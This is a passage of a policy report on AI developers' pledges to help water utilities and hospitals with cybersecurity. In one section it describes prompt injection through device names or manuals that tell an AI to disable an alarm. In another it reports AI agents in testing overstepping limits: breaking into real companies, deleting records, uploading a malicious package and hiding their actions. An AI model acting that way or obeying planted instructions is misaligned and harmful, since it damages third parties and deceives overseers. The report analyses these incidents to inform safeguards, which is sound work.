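The institute credits its coaches, reporting that 76.7% of utilities with a coach finished, compared with 23.3% of those without. Those can't be completion rates, because 76.7% of the 60 utilities that started with a coach is 46, and only 43 utilities finished in total. The percentages look like shares of the 43 finishers, which would mean that 33 of the 60 coached utilities finished, compared with 10 of the 12 without a coach. Utilities that declined a coach may have had more capable staff, so the pilot doesn't show whether coaching helps. It gives better evidence about recruitment. More than 1,000 phone calls brought in only a handful of utilities, while water associations recruited most of those that enrolled and finished.

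DEF CON Franklin, a project that grew out of a hacker conference, had sent 27 volunteer experts to 21 utilities in seven states by August 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported. They changed default passwords, set up stronger logins and mapped networks that contractors had never documented. Almost none of the utilities had a written plan for responding to an attack. In Wilder, Idaho, the public works superintendent learned to use a second proof of identity at login and then taught it to officials from neighbouring towns. Other utilities dropped out because they had more urgent work, such as replacing lead pipes.

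Franklin also studied security companies' free offers to water utilities and found most of them useless. Some required the utility to buy an expensive device first, and others produced data that only a paid consultant could interpret. Model credits could easily have the same problem.

In August 2026, Franklin and the National Rural Water Association opened the Water Watch Center, which pays security companies to monitor small utilities. When the monitoring software detects an attack or a weakness, the company sends the utility a report, and the utility either fixes the problem or asks for a volunteer, according to Channel Dive. By late November the centre was helping utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*), and more than 100 systems had contacted it (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). That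 is quick growth for a new service, but those systems are about 0.2% of the country's community systems. The centre has not yet published figures on attacks stopped or flaws fixed.

Two newer efforts are also too new to judge. Project Watershed 250, a six-month federal pilot in Texas, gives water utilities free test attacks, assessments and hardening (eSecurity Planet, *Project Watershed 250*). Sabin (2026) lists 13 companies providing services, including Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic (*Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*). In October, Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute, a training body, announced $10 million to give up to 500 small utilities monitoring tools, staff to install them, and training, which is $20,000 per utility if all 500 take part (Greig (2026), *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced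 utilities bolster cybersecurity*). The package includes hardware and continuing support, so it may avoid some of the hidden costs that Franklin found in other free offers.

### Access is not capacity

The main criticism of model access after the technology industry's open letter in August 2026 came from Summer Craze Fowler, an adviser at the security research firm IANS, who argued that access to frontier models won't help an operator whose staff don't know what to do with it. Somebody at a local water company would also have to build controls around the model, Fowler said. Wolfgang Goerlich, a colleague, pointed out that none of the letter's 116 signatories was a hospital or a water utility. IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) still identifies a use for free access, which is to have a model sort a long list of vulnerabilities for staff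 who have no time to do it.

The pilots mostly support Fowler's criticism, but it applies to credits given directly to a utility. A developer can deliver help in other ways.

| Kind of help | What a developer can promise | What needs government |
|---|---|---|
| Managed monitoring | Free models for monitoring companies, and cash for their staff | Funding that continues after the grants end |
| Shared regional teams | Engineers on loan for a year or two | Permanent public posts |
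| Training | Courses and coaches | Credit towards an operator's licence |
| Money | Cash grants as well as credits | Regular funds that small systems can actually claim |
| Delivery through suppliers | Scanning and repair of the equipment makers' products | Minimum security rules for equipment |

Shared regional teams probably suit small utilities best. Rural water associations already employ circuit riders, technicians who travel from one small system to the next, and both Tisdale and the Cyber Readiness Institute want to add security to that work. About 45,500 community systems serve fewer than 10,000 people. Hiring one security technician for every 50 systems would take 910 technicians, who could each spend four or five days a year on each system. At an assumed $150,000 per technician, this would cost about $137 million a year. The Energy Department's security office gets about $200 million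 a year for the energy sector alone, according to Tisdale, and water has no equivalent. OpenAI's $1 billion is mostly credits, but the same amount in cash would pay for about seven years of circuit riders.

Existing public money often misses the smallest systems. Tisdale helped design the federal cybersecurity grant programme for states and towns, and now argues that it fails rural water systems because towns have to contribute their own money and wait to be repaid. In August 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency announced $11.75 million in grants for midsize and large drinking water systems (EPA (2026)). According to EPA, an earlier round was open only to systems serving at least 10,000 people, which excludes more than 91% of community systems. Jake Braun, Franklin's founder, is seeking charitable grants for the Water Watch Center but thinks the federal government ultimately has to step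 in (Geller (2026), *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*).

Governments can also help without spending much. After one operator submitted a certificate from the Cyber Readiness Institute's course, New York State began counting the course as four hours towards renewing a wastewater licence. Operators have to complete training hours anyway, so the course takes them almost no extra time.

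Helping hospitals through their suppliers looks especially promising. A repair at a company like Change Healthcare protects thousands of hospitals that would never have seen the flaw. A developer can offer that company its models and engineers but can't make the company accept them. A regulator, however, could require the company to meet a standard.

### AI agents on live control systems

An operator with two employees will be tempted to let an AI agent do the work. That is fairly reasonable on the office network, where wrongly disconnecting a computer at night is only a nuisance. On the pump network, the same kind of mistake can burst a pipe or leave a hospital without water.

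An agent meant to help can give a wrong command. Suppose it detects low pressure and starts a second pump, but has no record that a crew has closed a valve downstream. The pressure jumps before anyone notices. Language models can also invent plausible readings or facts. Guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology.

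Attackers can also hide instructions in the data that an agent reads, which is called prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of text, so it may mistake data for instructions. An attacker could put a line in a supplier's manual, or in the name of a device on the network, telling any AI that reads it to switch off an alarm. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the think tank CSIS, warns that such prompts can turn a defensive system against its owner.

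Both problems become more dangerous when the agent has more permissions than it needs. A busy superintendent might give it the engineer's login so it can read the controller settings, and that login probably also lets it change them.

Few operators seem to have put AI agents in safety-critical roles. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found none in their interviews at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations, but they found that staff at 26 used public AI tools without approval. A small utility probably can't prevent this, so an approved tool with clear limits seems safer than a ban that employees ignore.

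### Models that broke into real systems

Agents can also leave the systems they are supposed to work on. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the first of several such incidents to be disclosed. OpenAI's agent also tried to hide what it had done, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Meta and Google later confirmed cases of their own, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

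Anthropic has published the most detail, on four cases in which its models were doing hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. One model mistook a real company for the fictional one in the exercise because their names were similar, and it downloaded user data and deleted records. Another uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In another case, a model broke into other organisations' systems after finding no way to abort its task. Anthropic judged that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that they were acting on real systems.

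Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorised actions online.

Asking a model to check a utility's settings is different from Anthropic's exercises, in which the models had orders to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic considers the models' harmful behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. When it recreated one of the exercises, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. That rate is still far too high for anything connected to a pump, and a utility that orders a test attack on its own network would be giving a model much the same kind of task as the exercises did.

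### What an operator should demand

The official guidance and these cases support five conditions for using an AI agent near control equipment. An operator can write these conditions into a contract, and a developer could promise them to all operators at once.

The agent should start with read-only access, and preferably with no connection to the control network. The guidance recommends sending data out of that network to the AI system, so that the AI never has persistent access to the network. Anthropic's models went online even though they had been told they were offline, so instructions to an agent can't replace physically disconnecting it.

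Tests should run on a copy of the system, such as a spare controller or a simulation. Someone has to check that the copy is cut off from everything else, because Anthropic's exercises failed on this point. The test plan should also list the exact addresses the agent may access, because a name can match the wrong company.

A person who understands the plant should approve every change before the agent makes it. This works only if the agent sends few requests and explains the likely effect of each one on the equipment. An operator who gets 200 requests in a shift will start to approve them without reading them. The agent also needs its own login, so that staff can tell from the records which changes it made.

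The operator must be able to stop the agent immediately, without asking the developer or relying on the agent to obey. For the invented town, that could be a clearly labelled switch that cuts the agent's connection while the pumps keep running on their ordinary controls. Staff should try the switch during the manual drill. The agent should also have an approved way to give up on a task.

Finally, the developer should give prompt notice when something goes wrong, including at another customer. A reasonable deadline might be 24 hours after the first credible suspicion, with details to follow. The guidance also asks suppliers to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, even if no harm has occurred yet. The operator should keep its own logs, since the developer may not notice a problem for months. Anthropic found one of its cases, from January 2026,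 only in August, because its first search had missed the records.

A town with two plant staff can't negotiate any of this with OpenAI or Google. The National Rural Water Association's state affiliates serve more than 31,000 utilities, so the association could negotiate one standard contract with each developer and let its members sign it. A hospital association could do the same, but its contract would also need to cover building equipment. The American Hospital Association (2025) has told its members that the guidance applies to their energy controls, ventilation and life-safety systems.

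## How firm are the promises made so far, and how could they be checked?

Frontier developers have made few promises to governments that an outsider could check, and none of the five main ones carries a penalty. OpenAI's $1 billion pledge is the most specific promise to help operators because it has a sum and a target date, but OpenAI alone decides who benefits. The White House accord of September 2026 has deadlines and outside auditors, but it covers the companies' own models and contains no promises to operators. When researchers scored 16 companies on earlier promises to the White House, the average score was 52% overall and only 17% for protecting models from theft. Governments could get firmer promises by asking for named recipients, dates and results, and by putting the most important ones into contracts or law.

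### The main promises compared

| Promise | What, and to whom | By when | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Outside testing, information sharing, protection of models from theft and other practices; to the US government | No dates | Nobody | Bad publicity |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | A published plan for managing severe risks; to the British and South Korean governments | February 2025 | Nobody | Bad publicity |
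| Open letter, 27 August 2026 | Access, funding, training and hands-on support, especially for poorly funded infrastructure defenders; to no named body | No dates | Nobody | Nothing stated |
| OpenAI's pledge, 3 September 2026 | $1 billion, mostly in subsidised access to its Daybreak programme; to defenders with small budgets | Target of six months | OpenAI | Nothing stated |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Controls and audits of the companies' own models; to the president and the public | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An auditor that the company hires, and its board | Nothing stated |

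Seven companies made the first White House commitments in July 2023, under President Biden, and nine more joined later. The commitments hardly addressed infrastructure. The most relevant one was a promise to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, with cyber threats as one example. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press at the time that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable.

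Companies made the Seoul commitments at a summit in South Korea the following year. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists three outcomes expected of the companies: managing severe risks, being accountable for doing so, and being open with outsiders about their approach. These commitments were easier to check than the earlier ones in one respect, because each company also had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and anyone can see whether it did. But each company set its own limits on acceptable risk, so it could keep this promise with a weak framework.

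### What the open letter asks for

The August letter, which news reports called a pledge, reads more like a list of recommendations. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* introduces its requests with "Here's what we think needs to happen next" and addresses them to every organisation, cybersecurity companies, governments and frontier developers. A company that signs agrees with the list but doesn't say how much of the work it will do itself.

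Frontier developers should provide "responsible model access, significant funding, training, and hands-on support", especially to infrastructure defenders with few resources. They should also pay for authorised testing, report flaws privately, supply verified fixes, and give governments, security firms and open-source maintainers credible threat assessments. This list is sensible and covers most kinds of help a utility could want, but a company could call either $1 million or $1 billion in funding "significant".

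The letter says cybersecurity companies should measure progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. It sets no such measures for frontier developers, although the same ones would suit them well. Sophos, a security company that welcomed the letter, also wants to judge progress by whether defenders fix weaknesses and stop attacks.

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported a more specific request, that developers give defenders their most capable response models during major cyber incidents. The text on OpenAI's website two days later asked developers for model access in general but didn't mention incidents specifically, so Axios may have worked from a different version. The incident clause would have been useful because a hospital under attack can't wait for a vetting decision, and because someone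 could later check whether the hospital had received access.

SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* reported nearly 130 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI added three commitments of its own: subsidised access to its cyber models, a programme in which companies test their defences with authorised partners, and continued publication of security tools and findings. The subsidised access became the $1 billion pledge a week later.

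### How firm is the $1 billion?

OpenAI's pledge is the only one of the five promises that includes a quantity. It also has a soft deadline, since OpenAI is "targeting" the credits to be used within six months. Anyone can ask OpenAI in early March 2027 how much defenders have used, but nobody outside the company will know unless it publishes the figure.

The metrics OpenAI has published so far describe activity. For example, OpenAI reports that its second meeting with utilities drew participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia, who together serve more than half the US population. The meeting may have been very useful, but attendance doesn't show that any of those utilities is now harder to break into.

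A water utility that applied and got nothing would probably have no legal claim. In American law, a promise of a gift usually isn't binding unless the recipient gives something in return or reasonably relies on it. Reasonable reliance would be hard to show here, since OpenAI's request form guarantees neither eligibility nor funding. OpenAI could make the promise firmer at little cost by signing agreements with a few associations of small operators, each for a stated share of the money.

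### What the accord covers

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes or paraphrases nearly all of it. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

1. It monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and making sure that models don't break into other systems.
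2. An internal team makes sure that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord makes no promises to the people who run power and water systems, and it doesn't mention giving them early access, patches, money or warnings. It covers cybersecurity only as a danger that a company's own models might pose. A company could therefore comply fully without helping any utility fix a vulnerability. Utilities could still benefit indirectly, since a model that stays inside its test environment can't get into a pump network the way several models got into other companies' systems in 2026.

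The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force and set some. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post, citing Reuters) reports that each company will form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and will have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

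By New Year an outsider can check whether each company has hired an auditor, but it is harder to establish whether the auditor is any good. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or limit the audit to the controls it considers strongest. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is right. The accord also doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

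Some of the promises in the voluntary White House AI safety accord required little new work, because the signatories had already adopted several of the practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump called it "morally binding". The people involved disagree about its purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's text allows for later laws.

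### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

The best evidence concerns the 2023 commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, and each scored at least 60%. The overall average was 52%, so the other ten must have averaged less than 46%.

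The companies were weakest on security. They scored an average of 17% for protecting model weights from theft, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, according to the abstract of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* This promise matters to infrastructure because anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without refusals, vetting or monitoring.

A company that scored zero may still have had security, because the researchers could score only public information and companies have good reasons not to publish how they guard their most valuable files. The low score therefore partly reflects what companies didn't disclose. But the public can't tell a well-protected company from a careless one, and the government created no way to find out. The researchers regard the lack of any monitoring as a key design flaw. They also found much of the wording so vague that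 it was unclear what a company had to do.

The Seoul commitments produced more written plans. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. These grades measure the quality of the plans, and a company may still faithfully follow a poor one. Demanding nuclear-style procedures from such a young industry is also a bit harsh. It may be fairer to compare companies with the industry's own best practices. A company that copied the strongest practices of its peers would have scored 54%.

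Since then the documents have improved more than the means of enforcing them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical limits, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to decide. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so its grades tend to be harsh.

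A dispute over one of Google's models shows how a vague term can make a promise impossible to check. Google's framework commits it to run new safety evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a hard reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. An ordinary reader would call that increase material. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Model Republic asked whether Google had published new evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have had a defensible reading of its own rule, but there is no independent body to settle such questions before a release.

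### Rewriting a vague promise

Suppose a developer offers a government this clause: "The company will support critical infrastructure defenders." A free webinar would satisfy it. Here is a version that somebody could check, with made-up numbers:

> The company will pay for technicians to help 500 water systems, each serving fewer than 10,000 people. The National Rural Water Association will choose them by 31 January 2027 from systems with control equipment that strangers can reach over the internet. By 30 September 2027, at least 450 of them will have no control equipment exposed in this way. CISA will check this by scanning their internet addresses, scan again 90 days later, and publish both totals. If either total is below 450, the company will pay the association $40,000 for each system by which the lower total falls short.

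Each change closes off an easy way to keep the promise without helping anyone.

The clause names small water systems as the recipients, because "defenders" could also mean a bank with 300 security staff. The association picks the 500 systems, so the company can't choose the ones that need the least work. Each system must have exposed equipment at the start, so the company can't take credit for towns that were already safe.

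Specifying a quantity, here 500 systems, lets both sides estimate the cost beforehand. Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute will spend $20,000 per system if their programme reaches its full size. At that rate, 500 systems would cost $10 million.

A September deadline gives technicians eight months, which should be enough time to find contractors a safer way to log in. The deadline also has to come before the help loses its value. If a comparable open-weight model appears in spring 2027, it would be worth adding an earlier deadline for the first 100 systems.

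The company has to achieve a result, which is getting equipment off the internet, and hours of training don't count towards it. Developers will fairly object that they can't force a town to accept help, so the target is 450 rather than 500, and the association could replace towns that drop out. The second scan detects equipment that somebody reconnects after the technician leaves.

CISA could serve as an independent checker because it gains nothing from a good result for the company. It already scans operators' internet-facing systems for free on request, so the check needs no new technology, though the towns would have to consent. A developer that prefers a private checker could extend the contract of the auditor the accord requires it to hire.

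If helping a town costs $20,000 and the penalty for not helping is $10,000, a company could save money by failing. The clause therefore sets the penalty at twice the cost of the work. Even if every system failed, the company would owe $18 million, which a frontier developer could easily pay, so it may worry more about the published total.

The result is still narrow. A town could pass the scan and still have a factory password on every pump, so a real agreement would need a few such clauses. A scan also can't show whether staff can run the plant by hand. A checker would have to visit to find that out, but only a random sample of systems. If the company reports that 90% of 500 systems have passed a manual drill and the true figure is 80%, a random sample of 50 has only about a 5% chance of matching the reported rate with 45 or more passes.

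### Numbers that go up while the pumps stay exposed

Developers tend to report what they can count in-house, such as flaws found, credits issued and organisations approved. These numbers can all grow quickly while operators stay as exposed as before. In an invented case, 200 utilities run the same pump program, and a developer starts to scan it and gives the utilities credits.

| | End of March | End of June |
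|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 10 | 60 |
| Credits issued | $200,000 | $2 million |
| Flaws patched by the code's maintainers | 2 | 30 |
| Updates that the supplier has shipped | 0 | 1 |
| Utilities that an attacker could still get into | 200 | 195 |

The first three rows show increases of six, ten and fifteen times, which would look good in a press release. The last row shows that five utilities have become safer by disconnecting their controllers. The supplier's update hasn't protected anyone yet because the utilities are waiting for a planned shutdown to install it.

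Installing the update may not be enough either. An attacker needs only one way in, so a utility that fixes 30 of 60 flaws may be about as easy to enter as before. If those 30 include the few flaws that an attacker can reach from outside, the update helps a great deal, but a count of patches doesn't show whether they do.

Credits have the same weakness. For the hypothetical town of 3,000 people, a developer would report $10,000 of support, but the town was protected because a superintendent and a contractor agreed to close the connection through an old modem.

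Finding more flaws can increase the danger for a while, because finders with fixed deadlines will publish some details before utilities have installed the patches. Developers should keep looking, since attackers are looking too, but they should report how many named operators have installed each important fix alongside the number of flaws they found. Suppliers and operators hold most of the information about installation, so a promise to publish it has to include them.

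### The case for keeping promises voluntary

Companies can make voluntary promises quickly. OpenAI, for example, went from an open letter to a billion-dollar offer in a week. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on hacking, help that has to wait for a new law may come after attackers have caught up.

Voluntary promises are also easier to change than laws. By the autumn of 2026, several models had overtaken Claude Mythos Preview, so a law passed that April to give hospitals access to it would have been out of date. Companies can try different kinds of help and drop the ones that fail, as security firms should have done with the free products that water utilities couldn't use. One voluntary agreement can also cover companies in many countries, as the Seoul commitments did, without anyone having to reconcile those countries' laws.

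Penalties can also lead companies to promise less, because a company that might have to pay for missing a target will have its lawyers set a cautious one. OpenAI might not have announced $1 billion if towns could sue over their share of the money.

### The case for contracts and law

The record of the 2023 commitments is the main argument against relying on goodwill. Companies did worst on security, which is expensive and mostly invisible to customers. Helping a rural water district has the same drawbacks. A company that lends 100 engineers to utilities also has 100 fewer working on its products, which puts it at a disadvantage to competitors that lend none.

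Voluntary promises don't cover companies that don't sign them, and Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the accord. Companies that do sign can change their minds. In July, the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse changes in the third version of its own safety policy.

Contracts avoid much of this without new legislation. A government that buys scanning or engineers' time can set the recipients, the dates and the penalty, and pay only when the work is done. It could also agree to buy a company's models for its own use only if the company helps operators. The drawbacks are that the public pays and a company can decline.

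Law makes most sense for duties that are easy to perform but useless unless every developer performs them. Examples include telling an operator within 24 hours that a model has got into its systems, reporting dangerous flaws to the people who can fix them, and publishing how much promised aid operators have received. A law ordering companies to supply engineers for free would invite a court challenge, and companies might not send their best people. Contracts suit that work better, and voluntary pledges remain useful for things nobody has tried before.

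California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives legal force to companies' own promises. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Because each company writes its own framework, the law may encourage cautious wording. It covers catastrophic risks from a company's own models, so a promise to help water utilities would fall outside it unless lawmakers extended the law.

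### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, and none had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would demand:

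- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

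These proposals would mainly control models. In Transformer's account, none of them would require a developer to give operators access, money or engineers. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act comes closest to helping a utility directly, because a town could seek compensation if a developer's model broke into its pump network during a test. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in the middle of 2028.

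Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A model that made it easier to shut down small water systems one at a time might not meet that test. Evaluators would not need a licence, which leaves open Desai's question about who is fit to audit. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

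To help operators, a legislator could add a short section to any of these bills requiring each large developer to report twice a year on what it had promised to infrastructure operators, what they had received and what had changed as a result. This would not oblige developers to give operators anything, but it would provide the monitoring that the 2023 commitments lacked.

### Antitrust and liability protection

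Governments can also offer to reduce companies' antitrust risk in return for firmer promises. Antitrust law restricts what frontier developers may agree among themselves, because they are competitors. Dividing up open-source libraries so that two companies don't scan the same code is probably safe. An agreement on how much to charge hospitals, or on how long to hold back a new model so that defenders can prepare, is riskier. The December meeting doesn't change this, because a voluntary accord with the president can't suspend antitrust law.

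The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities for defensive purposes without breaking antitrust law, and protects them from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules. But it was written for warnings between companies and doesn't clearly cover a joint delay to a model's release. It is also a poor basis for a long commitment, because Congress let it lapse in October 2025 and revived it the next month for only a short period. Congress could pass a lasting version that lists the joint work allowed, such as removing duplicate reports and agreeing on a minimum interval between giving a model to defenders and selling it to everyone.

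Liability is a more direct worry for a company that sends engineers to a plant. If its patch stops the pumps, the town may sue, while a company that stayed away wouldn't face that claim. A law could protect developers that follow agreed precautions, such as testing on a spare controller and getting the operator's approval for each change. It shouldn't cover recklessness or a model that breaks into a system nobody asked it to touch. If it did, towns would pay for developers' mistakes, and developers would have less reason to avoid them.

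## Do such commitments bring safe deployment sooner, or slow innovation?

Commitments to defenders have so far sped up deployment more clearly than they have slowed it. Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations Claude Mythos Preview roughly two months before the public could use a model of that class. The best-documented delays of 2026 had other causes. Anthropic lacked the safeguards for a general release, and two US government interventions in June kept one company's model from the public for 19 days and another's for 13. There is little evidence yet that defenders' repairs have made any model safer to release, because most of the flaws that models find still have no known patch. There is also no good public measure of what was lost because of the delays.

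### How a head start could speed up release

The argument that commitments bring safe deployment sooner has four steps:

1. A developer gives defenders a model before attackers can get anything as good.
2. The defenders find the worst flaws and get the fixes onto working systems.
3. An attacker who later gets a similar model can do less damage with it.
4. The developer can therefore release the model sooner than it otherwise would, or with fewer restrictions.

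Each step depends on a different premise. Step 1 requires the developer to have a real lead over rivals and open-weight models. Step 2 requires people to write and install patches quickly, which they often don't. Step 3 assumes that attackers would have used those flaws, rather than a default password or a newer flaw that only the next model can find. Step 4 assumes that whoever decides on the release takes the repairs into account.

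### How it could slow things down

The opposing argument is really four separate objections.

| Objection | What has to be true for it to hold |
|---|---|
| The developer loses revenue and the public loses benefits while a model waits | The wait comes on top of the developer's own testing instead of running alongside it |
| Early access leaks trade secrets | Officials or partners guard the model less well than the developer does |
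| Large firms gain an advantage | Early access goes mostly to them, and small firms can't afford the extra work |
| Rivals and open-weight models don't wait | They are close behind, and customers will switch to them |

Critics of the US government's actions in June 2026 relied mostly on the last objection. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releasing and exporting American models could slow US innovation and help Chinese rivals. According to Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026), Anthropic similarly warns investors in the prospectus for its share sale that tighter Western rules could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and scale faster.

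### What a head start protects

An invented example shows how long a head start has to be. Suppose a model finds a serious flaw on day 0 and the software's maintainers release a patch on day 14, which is about the average Anthropic reported for serious flaws. Operators then update their devices evenly over the next 180 days. After a head start of H days, the share of devices with the patch is:

**share protected = (H − 14) / 180**

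Vendors update other software centrally. A patch for a browser or a cloud service might reach all users within a week of its release, so the software is fully protected by day 21.

| Head start | Devices updated over 180 days | Software updated centrally |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0% | 0% |
| 30 days | 9% | 100% |
| 90 days | 42% | 100% |
| 180 days | 92% | 100% |

A month is plenty of time to patch browsers but almost no use for patching pump controllers. The 30-day review in the US order of June 2026 may achieve even less than the table suggests, because the government has the model during the review but the suppliers who would write the patches may not. If government testers don't tell suppliers about the flaws they find, the review leads to no patches, though CISA could still use the results to warn utilities.

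On 2 June 2026 Anthropic estimated that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. In the example, 93% of the slowly updated devices would have the patch within six months (about 182 days), and the rest would have it by day 194. So if the estimate was right, defenders who started in June had nearly enough time even if those models arrived in six months.

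One rival, OpenAI, was much faster, announcing GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the model as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but it had safeguards, so its arrival didn't give criminals the same abilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, was more of a problem. It arrived in November, five to six months after Anthropic made its estimate. For an operator that is slow to update, the head start ends when attackers can get the abilities without safeguards, which may be well after the developer's public release.

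The example optimistically assumes that every flaw gets a patch. By November, only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers had a known patch. At that rate, a 180-day head start would close about 11% of the openings (12% of 92%). A longer head start helps very little until maintainers can fix more of the flaws reported to them.

### Two months for Mythos Preview's class

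Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview from early April, and on 2 June it still lacked the safeguards it wanted for a general release. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* reports that it costs twice as much as Opus 4.8, the company's previous best public model.

Anthropic had sped up the work on safeguards by moving staff from other teams and doubling the number of people working on them in the month before the launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). That account attributes Fable 5's safety to the safeguards and doesn't mention repairs by Glasswing partners as a reason for the release. Relying on those repairs would have been odd, since by late May maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws reported to them. This case therefore doesn't support the last step of the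 argument for speed.

But Glasswing did bring deployment forward for its members. If Anthropic was unwilling to release the model without safeguards, the realistic alternative was to keep the model in-house until June. Mozilla would then have started work on its 271 Firefox flaws about two months later.

The public also got a more restricted model than the partners did. Fable 5 uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, with a much wider safety margin than in any earlier launch. If a contractor asks Fable 5 to look for flaws in a utility's billing program, the request may be sent to a weaker model. Better classifiers would help that contractor more than an earlier release would have.

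### From 90 days to 30

President Trump was due to sign an earlier draft of the June order on 21 May but cancelled the signing hours beforehand. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* reports that the draft failed after industry complaints of overregulation. It allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and the order he signed on 2 June allowed 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm.

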